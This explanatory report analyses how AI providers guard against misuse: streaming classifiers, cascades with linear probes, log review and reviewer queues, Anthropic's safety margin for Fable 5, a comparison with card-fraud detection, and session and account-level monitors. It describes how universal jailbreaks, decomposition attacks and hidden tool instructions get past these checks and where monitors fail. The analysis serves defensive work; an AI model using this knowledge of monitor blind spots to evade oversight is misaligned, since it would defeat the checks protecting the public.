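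Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined attacker would probably learn to do better.

The other tools available to an attacker now include other capable models, which could push *n* up. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Reflection's model Beam with Kimi K3, a model already available, instead of with a search engine. In a small trial where novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, those with Beam scored lower than those with Kimi K3. Beam therefore gave no uplift over Kimi K3, although an attacker could still have used Kimi K3.

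Reflection's trial involved no laboratory work either, though the company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until someone publishes laboratory results for current models, a developer that needs a value for *n* must rely on expert judgement, on trials that test planning but not laboratory work, or on a laboratory trial of models that most attackers would no longer choose.

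## Blocking in real time and reviewing logs afterwards

Nobody knows how many answers an attacker needs, so the safest course for a provider is to give him none. Real-time blocking is meant to do this, and when it works, there is no exposure window. With log review, the provider lets the answers through and tries to end the attacker's access before he has enough of them. Anthropic and OpenAI use both methods, mainly because of the way blocking fails.

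### How a provider blocks an answer

A classifier first checks the user's request. If the request is clearly dangerous, the provider refuses it before the model writes anything. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and a classifier checks the text as it appears. If the classifier flags the text as harmful, the provider withholds everything that follows.

The user may still get a reply. Anthropic can give the model extra instructions partway through a conversation, for example when a classifier suspects that the user wants to produce spam or malware. With Fable 5, Anthropic passes a blocked request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user.

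The provider has to decide how much text to hold back while the classifier works. Suppose a model writes an 800-word answer at 40 words a second. If the provider checks the whole answer before releasing it, every user waits 20 seconds plus the time the check takes, though almost all of them asked something innocent. If it checks and releases the text 20 words at a time, users wait only half a second plus a shorter check before the first words appear. But the classifier then has to assess each batch without seeing the text that follows. If the answer becomes recognisably dangerous only at word 500, the user already has most of the first 500 words. The provider can clear them from the screen, but the user may have copied them, and any program he was using to receive the text has already stored them.

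Published block rates can include attacks that were stopped too late. When Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing. An attack therefore counted as stopped even if the classifier interrupted the answer in its last sentence and the attacker already had everything he wanted. They acknowledge that this method may understate how often attacks succeed.

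Classifiers can also break down, and the provider must then either stop answering or give unchecked answers. Anthropic said in its 2025 safeguards report that if harmful questions got through during such an outage, it would consider this similar to a universal jailbreak in circulation, but worse.

### Classifier cascades

Every check uses computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, increased the computing needed by about 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. It also evaluated the model's answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own.

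The researchers replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This was harder to fool but cost about 50% more than the system it replaced. They then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. A false alarm from the cheap classifier leads only to a closer look, not to a refusal, so the researchers could make it very sensitive. The average cost of checking an exchange is

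cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers, and *e* is the share of traffic that the cheap one passes on.

In the first cascade, the lighter classifier used about a third as much compute as the heavier one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% as much compute as running the heavier classifier on all traffic. For the final version, the researchers replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes as it writes. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the 43% to about 5.5%. This is about an eighth of the first cascade's compute, consistent with the eightfold saving that the researchers report. With a newer classifier model and other improvements, the final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute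 as the exchange classifier they started with.

In a cascade, the second classifier, which uses more compute, checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it can't catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second correctly classifies 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%.

The researchers also had people attack each system. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

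| System | Cost compared with the old classifiers | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 |
| First cascade | 28% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 |

The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence that the final system is harder to break. If the final system were as easy to break as the old classifiers, red-teamers would find three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

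Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of them found an attack that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the first cascade either, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The red-teaming therefore shows that universal jailbreaks for the final system are hard to find, but not that there are none.

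To count false alarms, the researchers ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. In this shadow deployment, the classifiers scored messages without affecting users. They flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a provider that handles a million queries a day would block 500 of them, most presumably from innocent users.

OpenAI also uses cascades. Its first classifier for biological risks, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, only decides whether the conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempts to get dangerous information. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models, small, fast classifiers select the content that a slower model called Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that users don't have to wait, which means the same model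 can check content in real time or afterwards, depending on how long the provider is willing to delay the answer.

### The safety margin for Claude Fable 5

A classifier scores each exchange, and the provider chooses the threshold score for blocking. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some harmless or nearly harmless requests. It calls these requests a safety margin and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

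In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, and work that is dangerous in the wrong hands but routine for security professionals, such as developing exploits. It allows many lower-risk requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them. These blocked requests make up much of the margin.

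The margin is supposed to make weak jailbreaks nearly useless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests in the margin, where the answers give him little help, and he needs a stronger jailbreak to get anything dangerous. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 weak, including the one from Amazon that led to the model's suspension. The argument works only if Anthropic is right about which requests are nearly harmless, and that was in dispute in Amazon's case.

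The margin inconveniences honest users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker model. We cannot compare this directly with the 0.05% of queries for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries. The classifiers also cover more subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and the development of advanced AI.

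The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

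Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful requests and to research that could be used for harm, but it doesn't say how many of these the classifier misses. We therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier, which could reduce both kinds of error, and how much came from accepting a little more risk.

### What blocking achieves alone

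Suppose that a classifier blocks 95% of harmful attempts, that each attempt has the same chance of getting through, and that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next. If *b* is the share blocked, an attacker who needs *n* answers must make, on average,

attempts = *n* / (1 − *b*)

If a classifier lets 5% of attempts through, someone who wants 50 answers needs 50 / 0.05, or 1,000, attempts. At 100 attempts a day, that takes ten days, compared with half a day without the classifier.

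He also sets off about 950 blocks, each of which is a flag. If the provider bans an account after ten blocks, he gets on average about half an answer from each account and needs roughly 95 accounts to collect all fifty. Even if the provider waits for 100 blocks, to avoid banning an innocent biologist, he gets only about five answers from each account. If nobody acts on the flags, the classifier only slows him down, and the delay is minimal if he uses software that sends 1,000 attempts an hour.

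Higher block rates greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In tests before release, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had drawn harmful answers in earlier testing, and 99.7% of prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. Getting 50 answers would take about 2,900 attempts at the first rate and 16,700 at the second. But both tests used attacks Anthropic already knew about.

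Attempts to get past a classifier are not independent when an attacker has a universal jailbreak, because if one attempt works, the next probably will too. Imagine two classifiers with the same published block rate of 95%, and attackers who each want fifty harmful answers. With the first classifier, every attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, so each attacker needs about 1,000 attempts and sets off hundreds of flags. With the second, one attacker in twenty has a jailbreak that always works, and the rest have nothing that works. The attacker with the jailbreak needs only fifty attempts and sets off no flags.

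An attacker who succeeds on one question seems more likely, but not certain, to succeed on the next. In Anthropic's public challenge, jailbreaks that worked on one question did not automatically work on the next, but red-teamers who had answered seven of the eight questions were far more likely than a beginner to answer the last. To estimate how quickly a real attacker could collect answers, we would need to know how successes cluster by person and method, which we can't learn from an overall block rate.

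A user who develops his own jailbreak may set off many flags with failed attempts before he succeeds, which gives the provider a chance to ban him first. If he instead copies a working jailbreak from a forum, he avoids those failed attempts, and the provider may see nothing unusual until it reviews its logs.

### From the log to a decision

When reviewing logs, a provider may run its strongest classifier on only a sample of conversations. Suppose it samples 10% of them, the classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones, and each harmful query is a separate conversation. The flag probability, *p*, is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The first flag comes, on average, at the eleventh harmful query, which the man with five answers a day reaches after two days. His chance of collecting forty answers without a flag is 0.91⁴⁰, or about 2%. If the provider samples only 1% of conversations, his chance rises to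 about 70%.

Random sampling is wasteful because most conversations are harmless. A provider can instead use low-compute classifiers to select conversations for the strong classifier to check, as OpenAI does. The risk is the same as in real time, since a jailbreak that evades the low-compute classifiers may prevent the conversation from reaching the strong one.

The stronger classifier's flags go into a queue for human reviewers. A reviewer reads the conversation and either dismisses the flag or passes the case on for a warning or a ban. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to business customers of its most capable models, only a small group of approved reviewers can read these conversations. Each time one of them opens a conversation, the system records the access in a log that reviewers cannot change.

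How long a flag waits depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose they can handle an average of 100 cases a day, working around the clock, and take cases in order of arrival. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for a simple queue gives

mean delay in days = 1 / (100 − *a*)

where *a* is the average number of cases arriving per day. The delay includes the review itself, which takes about 14 minutes.

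| Cases arriving per day | Mean delay from flag to decision |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes |
| 80 | 1.2 hours |
| 90 | 2.4 hours |
| 95 | 4.8 hours |
| 99 | 24 hours |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit |

The reviewers can clear 100 cases a day, so they soon catch up after a busy morning when 80 arrive daily, but when 99 arrive, every busy morning adds to a backlog that lasts for weeks. In this model, one case in twenty takes at least three times the mean delay, which is 3.6 hours at 80 arrivals a day and three days at 99. If the queue starts empty, though, the mean delay at 99 arrivals a day would take months to reach a full day, so a short busy period does less damage than the table suggests.

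A popular new jailbreak could overwhelm the reviewers much faster. If it brings in 300 extra cases in one day, the last of them would wait about three days for review. A team that normally gets 80 cases a day would need 15 days to clear the backlog. The enforcement delay would be longest when the most people are using the jailbreak.

A provider that gets 99 cases a day can cut the mean delay from a day to 1.2 hours by improving its classifier so that 19 fewer false alarms arrive each day, or to 1.1 hours by hiring enough reviewers to handle 120 cases a day. It can also move the most dangerous cases to the front of the queue. If five of the 99 cases get priority, their mean delay is about half an hour, while the others still wait about a day. This costs nothing extra, but the classifier has to recognise the worst cases before a person has looked at them.

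The reviewers in this example could not examine every real-time block either. A provider with a million queries a day and the 0.05% flag rate would send them 500 cases a day. To narrow these down, the provider would have to count repeated blocks on the same account or let a stronger classifier dismiss most of the cases.

### Comparing the two for each kind of harm

To compare the two methods, suppose that each attacker plans to use the model for ten days. Real-time blocking has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, and log review leads to a lasting ban on day 3. Harm depends on how many answers the attacker gets, and he does not send extra messages to make up for blocked ones. The table shows how much of the planned harm the provider prevents for each of the shapes of harm described earlier.

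| Shape of harm | Blocking alone | Log review alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 95% | 70% | 98.5% |
| Diminishing returns | 71% | 12% | 90% |
| Step at 40 answers, five attempts a day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step at 40 answers, 23 attempts a day | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Blocking is at least as good as log review in every row, because it works from the first message. But blocking prevents nothing when an attacker has a universal jailbreak, which leaves only log review. Log review doesn't stop fast attackers who need only a few dozen answers, so preventing their misuse depends almost entirely on how rare and short-lived universal jailbreaks are.

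The table also depends on the classifier recognising the harm. This is difficult with scams, because a message from an invented lover may look like any other affectionate message. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover fraud unless it involves malware or another kind of cyberattack, though the company says separate classifiers block some of the activities that these do not cover. Log review may catch more scams than real-time blocking, because a reviewer can see that one account is courting hundreds of people. A delay also matters less with scams, because the harm builds up steadily.

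The extra time available for log review does not always make it more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a slower model that reasons through a written policy. In another OpenAI test, its Safety Reasoner model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, and it did so for only 52% of the texts. The test was hard, and the score is not an error rate for real traffic, but it helps explain why providers still want a person to check before they close an account.

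When the provider refuses a request or announces a fallback, the attacker also learns immediately that the attempt failed and can try a different wording. Log review gives him no such feedback, so he may keep using the same account and method while the provider gathers evidence. The logs are also better evidence than a blocked request, because they contain the answers he received and what he did with them, while a blocked request shows only an attempt and may have come from a curious student.

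Real-time blocking requires the provider to pay for a check on every exchange, even if a cascade makes most of these checks very cheap. With log review, the provider can choose how much to examine and do the work when computers are idle, but it has to pay for storage and staff.

Log review is worse for privacy than real-time blocking because the provider has to keep the conversation, while a real-time classifier can read a message and discard it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of storage, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic announced a compromise in September after companies objected that the requirement made the model hard to use with sensitive information. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced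 its own system for monitoring without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which a customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems still search them for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, but send the flags to the customer's own reviewers. A bank has good reason to act quickly if someone has stolen its keys. But the enforcement delay could be longer than if Anthropic reviewed the flags when the misuser is one of the customer's employees or the customer has few reviewers.

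The new system will reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible companies can use Fable 5 and its successors without Anthropic storing their conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the real-time classifiers still check all their traffic. If someone gets past the classifiers with a universal jailbreak, Anthropic has no stored conversations from these customers to search.

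## What payment cards show about refusing at once or reversing later

Banks face a similar choice when a card payment looks suspicious. They can refuse it while the customer waits, or let it through and deal with any fraud afterwards. Cards are a useful comparison because published figures show how long each step takes and how much money is lost. However, banks can refund a payment, a remedy that AI providers lack.

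### One payment, from request to dispute

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy headphones for £130 from an online shop. The shop's bank, called the acquirer, sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the cardholder's bank, called the issuer. On the way, the network's software estimates the risk of fraud. Visa's *Risk Essentials* claims that Visa's software evaluates more than 500 attributes of a payment in about a millisecond. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* says the score runs from 1 (least risky) to 99 (most risky). The issuer then decides whether to approve the payment.

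If the issuer declines the payment, the thief gets nothing. If it approves, the shop sends the headphones, and getting the money back requires a dispute. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes the fraud checks, and Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes the later steps.

| Step | What happens | Time |
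|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The network estimates the risk | About a millisecond |
| Decision | The issuer approves or declines | Within about a tenth of a second |
| Clearing | The acquirer sends the final details and the network debits the issuer | Usually within a day |
| Review | Investigators check suspicious payments and can block the card | Minutes to several days |
| Chargeback | The issuer disputes the payment and takes the money back from the acquirer | Up to 120 days after the payment |
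| Pre-arbitration | The acquirer answers the issuer's objections | Up to 30 days |
| Arbitration | The acquirer answers again, and Mastercard decides who pays | Up to 10 days for the answer |
| Appeal | The losing bank asks Mastercard to reconsider | Up to 45 days after the ruling |

The 120-day limit comes from Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes*, a guide for shops. It applies to payments the cardholder did not authorise, which made up 41% of the Mastercard chargebacks in Elavon's figures for 2024. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists the same limit for fraud on Visa cards. The limits in the table add up to 205 days, so a dispute over a decision made in a tenth of a second can last more than six months.

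Even a successful chargeback only settles who pays for the headphones, and the thief still has them. According to *Chargebacks* (2026), which the research firm Javelin produced with Mastercard's sponsorship, merchants also report spending an average of $128 on each chargeback in fees and their own work. That is often more than the disputed product was worth.

### How long a stolen card keeps working

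Nguyen and colleagues measured the exposure window for cards on a real fraud-detection system. Only 1% of misused cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. *S*(*t*), the chance that the thief still has access, is therefore 99% after an hour and 70% after a day.

The instant check misses many frauds, partly because it has little time and partly because issuers set it to avoid declining genuine payments. A slower check then looks at the payment alongside the cardholder's earlier ones and sends alerts to investigators, who can handle only a limited number. Some frauds raise no alert, and the issuer learns of them when the cardholder complains, sometimes weeks later.

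Within a day of the first fraud, 70% of the cards had at least three more transactions. Since 70% were also still unblocked at that point, at least 40% of the cards must have had those transactions and still been unblocked. Some of the transactions were presumably the cardholder's own, but the researchers say the pattern fits fraud experts' suspicion that thieves use a card as often as they can in a short time. If so, most of the harm happens early, and blocking the card after a week prevents only a small part of it.

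The delay does give investigators more evidence. A first payment in a foreign country looks suspicious, but a series of payments there suggests that the cardholder is travelling. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to judge each payment using the four before it and the two after it. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, it detected fraud better than a comparable model that used only earlier payments.

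When an issuer learns in time that a card number has been stolen, it can cancel the card before anyone misuses it, so there is no exposure window. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, says its intelligence unit returned almost 2.8 million stolen card numbers to issuers in 2025.

### Approving, checking or declining

An issuer that declines a genuine payment loses a sale and may lose the customer. Let *s* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount the issuer loses if it approves a fraud, and *k* the cost of declining a genuine payment. Approving costs *s* × *A* on average, and declining costs (1 − *s*) × *k*. Declining is therefore cheaper when

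*s* > *k* / (*A* + *k*)

If *k* is £5 and the issuer bears the whole loss, it should decline a £100 payment when the chance of fraud is above 4.8%. For a £20 payment the threshold is 20%, and for a £1,000 payment it is 0.5%.

A step-up check gives the issuer a third option. It asks the customer for further proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to their phone. Suppose the check costs 50p per genuine payment, because some customers give up, and stops 80% of frauds. The cheapest choice for the £100 payment is then to approve it if the chance of fraud is below 0.6%, run the check if the chance is between 0.6% and 18%, and decline it if the chance is higher. The issuer now checks some payments it would have approved outright and declines fewer genuine ones.

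A spending limit caps the loss even when the fraud score is wrong. If a card allows £300 of purchases a day and the issuer blocks it five days after the first fraud, the thief can take at most about £1,500.

European law has required step-up checks for many payments since 2020. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the checks. Payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons, so the checks probably do not explain the whole difference. Fraudsters also target exempt payments, or trick cardholders into approving payments themselves. Fraud on European cards still cost €1.329 billion in 2024.

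British figures show how fraudsters adapt. In 2025, the industry prevented £1,333 million of card fraud and lost £595 million, so it stopped about 69% of attempted fraud by value, up from 61% in 2016. Total losses have barely changed since 2016, but the number of cases has risen from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance partly attributes the smaller losses to passcodes and similar checks, though criminals often talk people into revealing the codes.

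The share of fraud prevented can overstate the protection. If an issuer declines a thief's first two attempts to spend £100 and he succeeds with a third card, the statistics could show £200 prevented and £100 lost, although he got the full £100 he wanted.

### Labels that arrive late or never

A scoring model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. If an issuer trained its model on cards that thieves had begun to misuse the day before, the issuer would label about 70% of them as genuine, because nobody would have caught the fraud yet. If it waited 120 days for the dispute deadline to pass, it would have far more of the fraud labels, but its newest example of fraud would be four months old.

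Fraudsters change their methods in the meantime. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that until the labels arrive, an issuer can notice a change only if the payments start to look different. If thieves switch to amounts and shops that are common among honest customers, the issuer may see nothing unusual until cardholders complain.

Most research assumes that labels take a week to ten days, including a 2014 study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues that Nguyen and colleagues cite. One way to deal with the delay is to train two models. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), one model learns from investigators' recent decisions and the other from labels that arrive later. The system combines their scores:

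combined score = *w* × recent model + (1 − *w*) × delayed model

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The recent model can pick up a new kind of fraud within days, but it learns only from payments that had already raised an alert. The delayed model also learns from frauds that the system missed and cardholders reported.

Even the late labels contain mistakes. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so some fraudulent payments stay labelled as genuine. Other customers dispute payments they made themselves, because they forgot about a subscription or want to avoid paying. Javelin found that cardholders win nine out of ten disputes, so winning a dispute doesn't prove there was fraud.

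The issuer may never get a label for a payment it declines. If it declines every payment to a certain kind of shop, it may never learn that most of them were genuine. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. The issuer's estimate of how well its model works is merely out of date if labels are late for reasons unrelated to the model or to whether the payment was fraudulent, but it is biased if the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, and waiting does not remove that bias.

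One remedy is an audit in which the issuer approves a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline and sees which ones cardholders dispute. If it does this with 1,000 payments of £100, it can lose at most £100,000, plus the cost of handling disputes.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A refund can compensate a cardholder because his loss is a sum of money. An AI provider cannot take back a harmful answer, and the victims are usually not customers it could refund. The case for refusing at once is therefore stronger for AI than for cards, at least where the harm could be severe. If approving a harmful request does £1 million of expected damage and refusing an innocent one costs £5, then under the formula the provider should refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above one in 200,000. A threshold that low would block many honest users, as Anthropic's did when Fable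 5 at first refused almost every biology question.

The formula gives that answer only if the provider counts harm to outsiders as its own loss. If an issuer bore only £1 of every £100 fraud, with the same £5 cost for a wrongly declined payment, it would save money by approving any payment with less than an 83% chance of being fraudulent. Chargebacks and refund rules shift much of the loss back to banks and shops, which can act to reduce fraud. According to PwC Legal, customers still bore 38% of card fraud losses in Europe in 2024, and their share ranged from 12% to over 87% across countries. An AI provider risks lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation, but no comparable system automatically charges it for the harm its answers cause.

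However, making companies pay may not reduce the harm quickly. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many customers who were tricked into transferring money to criminals, yet losses from such scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. UK Finance concludes that refunds do not stop the fraud and wants technology companies to share the cost, but its members pay the refunds, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figures are also a poor test of the rule because many of the cases recorded in 2025 began earlier, as victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they were deceived.

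AI providers also get far fewer outside reports of which uses were harmful. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar payment on his statement has a reason to report it, but someone who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to complain about getting one, and his victims may never learn that he used an AI model. After 120 days without a dispute, a card issuer can be somewhat more confident that a payment was legitimate, but an AI provider that has heard nothing for 120 days may have missed the misuse.

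An investigator cannot tell from a £130 payment for headphones whether the cardholder made it. An AI provider has better evidence in this respect, because a reviewer with the right expertise can often recognise instructions for a weapon on reading them. The provider can therefore label the content of a conversation within minutes, even if it never learns what the user intended or did.

An AI developer can audit blocked requests without answering them. A card issuer can't do this as easily, because it often has to approve a payment to find out whether anyone disputes it. Misuse that the classifiers missed is harder to find. If one conversation in 100,000 contains serious unflagged misuse, reviewers who read 100,000 conversations at random would find one case on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

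Step-up checks are less useful for AI as well. A passcode helps show that the person paying is the cardholder, which is most of what the bank needs to know. An AI provider can check a user's identity too, but a biologist who passes that check may still want to build a weapon.

The comparison works best for stolen API keys, such as those used by the activist who attacked European political parties. The owner of a stolen key may notice charges he doesn't recognise and report them, as a cardholder would. The provider can then cancel the key and refund the owner, but it can't take back the answers the thief has already received.

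## Judging whole sessions and accounts instead of single messages

AI providers can look for misuse in a single message, a whole session (one conversation, or one task that an agent carries out), everything an account has sent, or several accounts that may belong to one person. A wider view gives the provider more evidence, just as card investigators judge a payment better when they can see the payments around it. But the evidence takes time to build up, and the attacker keeps receiving answers in the meantime.

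### Why harmless requests can add up to harm

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI models at each stage of recruitment. Many honest applicants also ask a model for a cover letter or help with interview questions, so the fraud becomes visible only when someone notices that one user is applying under several names.

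In a decomposition attack, a user deliberately splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. A better classifier for single messages cannot fully solve this problem, because honest people send the same messages. But each message may still be weak evidence of misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and a certain kind of question is three times as common among misusers as among everyone else. After one such question, the odds that the user is a misuser are about 3 to 100,000. If the questions are independent, each further one triples the odds. After ten, the odds are about 59,000 to 100,000, a probability of 37%.

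To test how well splitting works, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a strong model would refuse and a weak model could not answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing test questions to be more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept a question only if several strong models gave the same answer, safety-trained Claude models refused to answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, met these criteria. The researchers also made a set of cybersecurity questions.

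In the April 2026 revision, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the success rate was 50.6%. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some successes may have been guesses. Splitting had less of an advantage against models that refused less, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, several ordinary jailbreaks did better than splitting.

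The researchers then tested whether a classifier could recognise the parts one at a time. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random harmful message a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a widely available safety classifier, scored 71% on jailbreak prompts and 60% on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 89% and 76%. The test was hard because the harmless messages came from splitting similar questions that models normally answer.

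### When session monitors raise their flags

A monitor that processes the whole session can detect how its parts relate. Pramod and colleagues, who defined the harm window, built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent sessions to test whether monitors detect the harm at the right time.

| Kind of session | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful tasks split into parts (582) and harmless counterparts (583) | 1,165 |
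| Split harmful tasks mixed with harmless requests | 582 |
| Copies of harmful sessions in which the agent refuses | 1,644 |
| Sessions with a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output | 2,828 |

Labels mark the harm window in each harmful session, which runs from the first harmful commitment to the attacker's goal. The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were language models with different instructions and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The language models scored each session from 1 to 10 as it progressed, and the first score to reach a threshold counted as the flag. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions.

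The table shows how five configurations did on split tasks, all using the same language model.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, for harmful action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole session, for what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole session, for harmful action by the agent | 94% | 43% |
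| Suspicious passages that a first model picks out | 93% | 50% |
| Messages from the user and tools, for a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |

Reading the whole session helped a monitor notice the harm, but the monitor that flagged the most sessions was among the worst at timing. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early. The 21 that the researchers examined often fell on preparatory steps, though only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the session. When the researchers also accepted flags up to four messages before the window that counted as well timed, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked, and the monitors' ranking stayed the same.

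The timing figures are also rough. The researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results, and fixing it beforehand lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. An AI model labelled where each window on the split tasks began. In a comparison of 40 sessions, different models chose exactly the same starting message in 67.5% of them. The typical window for a split task was only ten messages long, so a small disagreement about where it began can change whether a flag falls inside it.

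The owner of a flagged account may be the victim of an attack rather than a misuser. In the sessions with a hidden instruction, someone else had planted it in an email or another source the user's agent read. Monitors that judged the agent's actions detected these attacks well, but a provider that banned every flagged account would ban the victims too.

In the copies where the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of sessions on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these as errors because no harm followed. But a refused request is useful evidence for a provider deciding whether to trust an account.

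The bigger obstacle to acting on a single session is that innocent users far outnumber harmful ones. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor flags 94% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones, it flags over 1,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one it flags. The provider can set a stricter threshold and miss more misuse, or it can wait to see whether the monitor flags the same account again.

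### Adding up the flags on one account

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an innocent user's queries and 20% of a misuser's. If the provider bans every account at its first flag, the misuser gets about five answers on average, but 64% of innocent users lose their accounts within 50 queries.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, makes better use of the flags. After each query, the provider divides the probability of the result for a misuser by its probability for an innocent user, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the account's score. The test continues until the score crosses an upper or a lower threshold (*Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks*, 2015).

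The thresholds depend on the error rates the provider will accept. Here it accepts falsely flagging one in 10,000 innocent accounts and missing 5% of misusers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Change after a flagged query | ln(0.20 / 0.02) | +2.30 |
| Change after an unflagged query | ln(0.80 / 0.98) | −0.20 |
| Score at which the provider flags the account | ln(0.95 / 0.0001) | 9.16 |
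| Score at which the provider clears the account | ln(0.05 / 0.9999) | −3.00 |

Four flags in a row are enough to reach the upper threshold, and fifteen unflagged queries in a row are enough to clear an account. A misuser's score rises by 0.2 × 2.30 − 0.8 × 0.20, or about 0.298, per query. Since 95% of misusers end at the upper threshold and 5% at the lower one, the average number of malicious queries before a decision is about

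(0.95 × 9.16 − 0.05 × 3.00) / 0.298 ≈ 29

The true average is slightly higher because the last flag usually pushes the score past the threshold. Clearing an innocent account takes about 20 queries.

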